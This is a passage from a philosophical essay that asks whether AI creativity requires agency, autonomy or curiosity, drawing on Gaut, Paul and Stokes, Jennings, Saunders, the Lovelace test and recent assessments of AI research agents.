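Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of creative problem solving, but some of the paper's coauthors attribute the failures to poor reasoning or to the agents' fixing on early conclusions. The evidence is also limited because there were only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the agents had no way to report that they had failed. The study's leaders disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

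A defender of the 2012 reply could cite the study as an example of autonomy without strong creativity. This is right about the engineering. The agents handled unexpected technical faults for days without help, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a similar agent had earlier built and released an iPhone app on its own. Such work often requires solutions that are new to the agent, but few of them would surprise a programmer.

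The agents in the study had only limited autonomy by the 2012 definition, which requires a system to adapt in pursuit of its goals. They received repeated warnings that they were missing their goal but did not change course. They also managed their time and money badly. The agents therefore lacked both creativity and autonomy at the same point, and the study can't show which lack caused the other.

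Researchers could test whether an agent fails because it lacks creativity or because it manages the project badly by changing one thing at a time. In one experiment, they could give the agent a promising new hypothesis once its own ideas had failed, then leave it alone. If it went on to write a good paper, it had lacked only the idea. In a second experiment, they could make the agent start again after every rejection without suggesting anything. If it then found a good hypothesis, it had been creative enough but had managed the project badly.

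Kirgis and colleagues' rerun of the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol slightly resembles the second version. Whenever the agent stopped early, the software gave it a new review and set it to work again. The new agent found better data than the first but still made no original contribution. This is only weak evidence of a shortage of ideas, because the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to develop the approach it finally chose.

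## Whether creativity requires autonomy

The research agents that failed to write an acceptable paper may have lacked creativity because they lacked autonomy. Many philosophers defend roughly this kind of dependence through the *agency condition*, which requires a creative product to come from an agent, usually one acting intentionally. If they are right, a system could learn extremely well and find many non-obvious solutions without being creative. The measure view could then hold only among agents, where differences in creativity might still indicate differences in learning power.

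Agency requires less than autonomy does. Pope Julius II commissioned Michelangelo to paint the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, so the goal came from someone else, but the work was still intentional and creative. If the Pope had dictated every brushstroke, Michelangelo would have had little room to be creative. The philosopher Berys Gaut accounts for such cases with a separate requirement, spontaneity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks nobody can act creatively by following an exact plan that fixes both the result and the means in advance. Together, agency and spontaneity require an agent to have some freedom over means, but not to choose its own goals.

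### Snowflakes, sunsets and praise

Gaut's argument for the agency condition starts from nature. A snowflake can have a unique and intricate shape, and wind can blow desert dunes into a pattern that nobody has seen before. Ismayilzada and colleagues mention another of his examples, the movements of the Earth's crust that produce valuable and sometimes original diamonds. The argument runs as follows:

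1. Some natural things are both new and valuable.
2. They are not creative.
3. Newness and value are therefore not enough for creativity.
4. The best explanation of what natural things lack is that no agent made them.
5. A creative thing must therefore come from an agent.

The fourth step is the questionable one, because a snowflake differs from a sculpture in other ways too. Nothing in a cloud rejects ugly crystals or repeats whatever produced a beautiful one. A definition of creativity could therefore exclude snowflakes by requiring a process that responds to the value of its results, without mentioning agents. Gaut's explanation still has some support, because people who believe that God made the sunset can sensibly call it creative. Their judgement seems to depend on whether they think somebody made it.

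Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, offer three more arguments, none of which they consider conclusive on its own. The first concerns how people justify calling something creative. They imagine a gallery visitor who calls Jackson Pollock's painting *White Light* creative. If a friend asks why, she will probably describe how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor. This suggests that her judgement was partly about the process all along. But it doesn't show that intention is the part of the process that matters, since people also justify calling AlphaGo's move 37 creative by describing how the program searched.

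Paul and Stokes's second argument is that it sounds contradictory to say that *Guernica* is creative but that no one is responsible for it. They explain this by saying that "creative" is a term of praise, and that we properly praise only those who are responsible for what they did. But the sentence may sound wrong only because everyone knows that somebody painted *Guernica*. It sounds less odd to call the eye a creative solution to the problem of seeing, although no one is responsible for it.

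Finally, Paul and Stokes imagine a world whose inhabitants produce things like our artworks and inventions by pure instinct, as easily as we breathe. They think such a world would contain no creativity. Readers who agree may be picturing something like a spider, which builds much the same web every time. But if the inhabitants met an unfamiliar disease and instinctively produced a new medicine that cured it, it would be less obvious that they lacked creativity. A critic of the agency condition could call them highly creative and say that the example assumes what it is supposed to prove.

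Supporters also disagree about how much agency to require. Paul and Stokes describe a minimal requirement, that the product be the non-accidental result of someone's agency. Gaut asks for *flair*, meaning the creator acts with a purpose, understands the domain, judges when its rules apply and evaluates the work along the way. AlphaGo had something like a purpose, since it selected moves likely to win, and it constantly evaluated positions. Its understanding is more doubtful, because it could not cope with a small change to the rules of Go.

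### Accidents, evolution and identical products

Gaut also imagines someone who knocks over a set of paints and happens to produce a beautiful pattern. The person is an agent but did not make the pattern intentionally, so the pattern isn't creative. The condition also excludes the random generator, even when its commands happen to free the robot's wheel. Simonton's formula gives that case a nearly perfect score.

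Accidental scientific discoveries are more complicated. In 1928 a mould accidentally contaminated one of Alexander Fleming's dishes of bacteria, and the bacteria near it died. Fleming recognised that this might be important and deliberately investigated the mould. Under the condition, his discovery can count as creative if the creativity lies in what he did after the accident. A system that produced the same contaminated dish and threw it away would not count as creative.

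Evolution is a harder case for the condition. It has produced new and effective solutions many times, including camera-like eyes in both vertebrates and octopuses, and nobody intended any of them. Unlike the process that shapes a cloud, natural selection favors what works. The philosophers Adrian Currie and Derek Turner argue on these grounds that evolution has a kind of flair without being an agent. Supporters of the condition can reply that we call evolution creative only figuratively, but that weakens their own appeal to how people talk about *Guernica*.

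Comparing two identical products with different histories is a more direct test. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul try something similar on their readers. They show images by an "up-and-coming visual artist", who turned a request for a calm still life in ethereal blue into a picture, and then reveal that the artist is a computer program. They expect readers to still find the images beautiful or arresting but hesitate to call the program creative. They don't test this prediction experimentally, but many people probably do react that way. If that reaction is justified, Monroe Beardsley's view that creativity belongs to the work itself must be wrong, because the images did not change.

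The exploration robot can help to separate the possible reasons for this reaction. Suppose three such robots free a trapped wheel with exactly the same movement of the sensor mast:

| Robot | How the movement came about | Intentional | Repeatable on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | It wanted the wheel free and worked out that the mast could be a lever | Yes | Yes |
| Second | A faulty wire made the mast jerk | No | No |
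| Third | A trained network turned sensor readings straight into a movement, with no goal or plan | No | Yes |

Almost everyone would distinguish the first robot from the second, but both the agency condition and a requirement of reliability explain that difference. The two requirements lead to different conclusions about the third robot, which is not creative under the agency condition. Under the measure view it is creative, because the network's ability to find effective new movements comes from what it has learned.

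Creativity also depends on a work's history in a way unrelated to agency. If one student works out a proof and another copies it, both act intentionally, but only the first is creative. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner accounts for this by requiring originality, which rules out copying. Agency is therefore not sufficient for creativity, even if it is necessary.

### Reliability instead of intention

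Some critics would require ability instead of intentional agency. In their view, a system is creative if it has produced something new and valuable because of how it is organised, and could do so again without relying on chance. This definition would exclude a monkey that typed one good poem at random, but include a sealed box that regularly produced masterpieces, even if it could not explain anything about them.

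Critics of the view that creativity requires intention note that people increasingly call generative AI creative, including some experts who deny that it has intentions. Either these people are misusing the word or it doesn't imply intention. The critics also point out that human artists often begin without a clear idea of what they are making and can't explain afterwards how they made it. Peter Langland-Hassan compares such an artist's mind to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums it, the strings harmonise because of how they are tuned, so the harmony isn't an accident even though the guitar doesn't intend it.

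The ability account requires variety as well as tuning, because a tuned guitar gives the same chord every time. On this account, intention seems important because it is evidence of ability. If a sculptor says what she will attempt, succeeds and can explain her choices, the result was probably not a fluke. Repeated success, adaptation to obstacles and knowledge that someone designed the system to create are also evidence of ability, but none of them is necessary for creativity.

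People who produce one great work seem to be an exception. Emily Brontë published a single novel, *Wuthering Heights*. On this account she is still creative, because writing the novel took many smaller creative steps and she could very probably have written another good one if she had lived longer. The account has more trouble with someone who has one brilliant idea, develops it with great care and could never have had another, a case the agency condition handles easily.

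How people talk about creativity is risky evidence for both sides. In a survey reported in *Creative Agents* (Moruzzi, 2023), people attributed less agency and less creativity to machines than to humans, and the two judgements tended to go together. That fits the agency condition, but the correlation doesn't show that people decide about agency first. Both judgements could depend on a third factor, such as how familiar the creator seems.

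Supporters of the autonomy condition are likely to reply that reliability doesn't earn praise. A kaleidoscope is designed to produce new and attractive patterns, and does so at almost every turn, but it deserves no credit for them. Critics can answer that a creative system, unlike a kaleidoscope, changes its approach when it meets an obstacle. This answer brings them closer to their opponents, because a system that adjusts its behaviour to reach a goal already has a simple form of agency.

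Those who think creativity doesn't require autonomy can also deny that calling something creative gives its maker credit. The word "generous" gives credit and applies to rivers only figuratively, whereas "strong" describes a capacity and applies literally to cranes. "Creative" seems more like "strong", since people call an ingenious torture device creative without praising the torturer. This weakens the argument from praise, but the intuition that somebody must have done the creating doesn't depend entirely on praise.

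Another response is to credit a machine's work to the people who programmed it, collected its data or wrote the prompt. Critics object that none of these people foresaw the result, but if Gaut is right about spontaneity, human creators don't fully foresee their results either. It seems better to ask who made the choices that raised the result above the ordinary. Someone who types a request for a still life in ethereal blue has made very few of those choices.

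### Machine agency and curiosity

The agency condition rules out creative machines only if machines can't be agents. Philosophers usually understand agency as a capacity for intentional action, which they usually take to require mental states. Helliwell (2026), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, considers this case against AI creativity less clear than it looks. Daniel Dennett, for example, thought we may attribute intentions to any system whose behaviour we can predict well by doing so. By that standard, a chess program intends to protect its queen. A stricter philosopher would say that the program only behaves as if it had that intention.

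Brainard (2025), in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, denies that current AI meets the agency condition for creativity, though it may meet the novelty and value conditions. She also proposes a new condition, curiosity, which she defines as a motivation to pursue epistemic goods such as knowledge and understanding. In her view, current AI lacks this as well.

Curiosity would bring creativity closer to autonomy, since a curious agent wants to find things out without being told to. The exploration robot explores because its makers gave it that goal. Schmidhuber's agents, which earn a reward for compressing their experience better, have a simple form of curiosity if all it requires is seeking what they can learn. If curiosity also requires caring about understanding, a built-in reward may not be enough. But the same doubt could apply to people, because evolution built in their curiosity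 too.

Creative people also may not all be curious in the relevant sense. A songwriter might write an original song purely out of grief, or an engineer might invent a device only to ruin a competitor. Defenders of the curiosity condition could reply that both still had to wonder what would work. But if that is enough, nearly all deliberate problem solving involves curiosity, and requiring curiosity adds little to requiring agency.

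### Accounts designed for machines

Some researchers have tried to describe the independence a creative machine would need without first defining an agent. In 2010 Kyle Jennings proposed three criteria for *creative autonomy*. The system must evaluate its work without asking for outside opinions. It must start and guide changes to its own standards without being told when or how. Neither its evaluations nor these changes may be purely random.

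A system can meet these criteria and still be influenced by other people. Jennings expected creative autonomy to develop through contact with many critics and other creators, as a system learned what each of them liked and had to decide whose opinion to take seriously. A painting program might start by imitating its critics' tastes, find that the critics disagree, and gradually form a taste that matches none of theirs.

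A language model that answers a single prompt meets only part of this. It can judge its own draft if the user asks, but the standard comes from its training and the prompt, and it is the same for the next user. A long-running agent might also write down criteria for a good solution, discover that they reward the wrong things and replace them. The new standard lasts beyond the task only if the agent can save and reuse it. One of the research agents described earlier similarly changed what it counted as success when it stopped trying to build an alarm and set out to argue that none could exist. It did this without being told to and not at random, but its paper was poor. A system can therefore have some creative autonomy and still produce nothing creative in the strong sense.

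Rob Saunders concentrated on motivation. His agents have an internal measure of interest that is low for familiar things, rises with novelty and falls again when something is too strange. One way to write such a curve is

$$I(n) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(n-n_1)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(n-n_2)}},$$

where $n$ is how novel the agent finds something. Interest rises around $n_1$ and falls around the higher value $n_2$, and $a$ determines how sharply. If novelty runs from 0 to 10, with $n_1 = 3$, $n_2 = 7$ and $a = 2$, a picture much like ones the agent knows, with a novelty of 1, has an interest of 0.02. A moderately unfamiliar picture, at 5, scores 0.96, and one close to random noise, at 9, scores 0.02 again. As the agent gets used to a style, its novelty falls and the agent moves on.

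In simulations by Rob Saunders and John Gero, agents made pictures and sent the interesting ones to each other. Agents whose taste for novelty differed greatly from the others' got little recognition, because the rest found their pictures either dull or too strange. Although the agents choose what to explore next without instructions, their designers choose the curve that determines how interesting they find each degree of novelty.

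A prompted language model has no comparable motivation while answering. It does not look for another topic after writing the same metaphor many times. A long-running agent that sets its own subgoals comes closer, but it normally chooses them because they serve the task it was given. It would meet Saunders's standard only if it sometimes pursued a question because it was interesting, which designers could arrange by adding a reward like his.

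The third account goes back to Ada Lovelace. In 1842 she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had no pretensions to "originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Stokes and Paul call this the classic statement of scepticism about creative computers. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci based the *Lovelace test* on it. A machine passes if it meets these conditions:

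1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from a process that the machine can repeat, not from a hardware fault.
3. The designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, can't explain how the machine produced the output from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions.

A program doesn't pass just because its programmers can't predict its output. The programmers of a chess program may not foresee its next move, but they can explain afterwards which positions it examined and why it chose that move.

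Whether a language model passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. Its developers can record every calculation behind a sentence and, if they save the random choices, reproduce the sentence exactly. If such a record counts as an explanation, no ordinary program can pass. If the developers must explain in understandable terms why the model made one joke rather than another, they usually can't, and the model passes easily. Even a bad joke would pass, because the test doesn't require the output to have value. A long-running agent's output is even harder to explain, because each step depends on earlier results, notes and tools.

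The test therefore measures the designers' understanding at least as much as the machine's creativity. If methods for interpreting neural networks improved, a network that once passed could fail without having changed. The same rule would make a composer less creative once neuroscientists could explain her brain.

| Account | Prompted language model | Long-running agent with its own subgoals |
|---|---|---|
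| Jennings | Can judge drafts but doesn't change its standards | Can change standards during a task, and later if it saves them |
| Saunders | No interests that direct its work | Only if it sometimes explores for interest's sake |
| Lovelace test | Passes if the explanation must be understandable | Passes on the same reading, usually more easily |

### Two assessments from 2026

Two papers from 2026 apply conditions of this kind to current agents. *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, by Franceschelli and Musolesi, separates *functionalist* creativity, which depends on observable results, from *ontological* creativity, which depends on the process, the person and the surroundings behind those results. It argues that agents built on language models have functionalist creativity, but not its transformational form. Nature also has functionalist creativity, since it produces shells and leaves that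 people find new, valuable and surprising.

They think that building a language model into an agent removes two obstacles to the second kind. The agent can generate a solution, test it and try again before it answers, which resembles how psychologists describe creative work. It can also respond to other agents and to a changing environment. Franceschelli and Musolesi still find three things missing:

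- Agents have no intrinsic motivation and act only on outside requests.
- They don't learn continually, because what happens in one task leaves the underlying model unchanged.
- They lack intentions and a personality of their own.

Franceschelli and Musolesi trace all three gaps to a lack of consciousness. For intentionality, they rely on the claim that a state can be intentional only if it could in principle be conscious, which many philosophers reject. The role of continual learning is also doubtful, because a musician who could no longer form lasting memories might still improvise a beautiful new melody. Evidence that people are more creative when a task interests them shows that intrinsic motivation helps, but not that creativity requires it.

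The other assessment doesn't require consciousness. In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, Zeng (2026) treats creativity as a repeated cycle of changing an incomplete situation and learning from the change. Most of the ten requirements are parts of this cycle. The exploration robot would have to represent its surroundings, attend to a relevant part of them, notice a problem, intervene, observe the consequences, update its knowledge and reconsider what is relevant. Its small steps would also have to add up to a larger structure. The last two requirements are that ethical and social values guide the work from the start and that the machine can live responsibly alongside people.

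Zeng gives most weight to reconsidering what is relevant, which distinguishes creativity from routine optimisation. A robot stuck in sand that tries a hundred ways of spinning its wheels stays within one frame. It changes the frame when it stops treating its mast as a support for sensors, or re-evaluates whether it needs to get out.

This account explicitly separates creativity from autonomy. An agent can carry out a long plan without help and never change the conditions under which it acts. Its goals may also come from outside, because Zeng defines machine intention as goal-directed action that takes account of its consequences. But to be creative, a machine has to find problems for itself, and one that only responds to explicit instructions remains a tool for human creativity. Zeng judges that current agents and discovery systems have some aspects of genuine creativity, but that their impressive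 results don't establish that they have the others.

| Condition | Franceschelli and Musolesi | Zeng |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and revises its results | Needed, and agents partly do it | Needed |
| Learns from the consequences | Needed, and agents don't do so lastingly | Needed |
| Finds its own problems | Helps creativity | Needed |
| Has interests of its own | Needed, and agents lack them | Not needed |
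| Is conscious | Needed | Not needed |
| Is guided by ethical values | Not needed | Needed |

The ethical requirement is the hardest to defend as part of a definition, since a machine could presumably devise an ingenious fraud, as a person can. Zeng also warns that a creative machine without ethical values may be powerful but dangerous, which suggests it would still be creative. The requirement makes more sense as a condition on the machines people should want to build.

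Better learning could supply some of the missing conditions but not all. Suppose an agent kept what it learned from every task, looked for problems nobody had pointed out and revised its view of what mattered. By Zeng's standard, it would be much more creative than current agents, and if it also met the requirements about values and people, it would have a strong claim to genuine creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi would still not consider it creative in the ontological sense unless it was conscious and pursued some of those problems out of its own interest.
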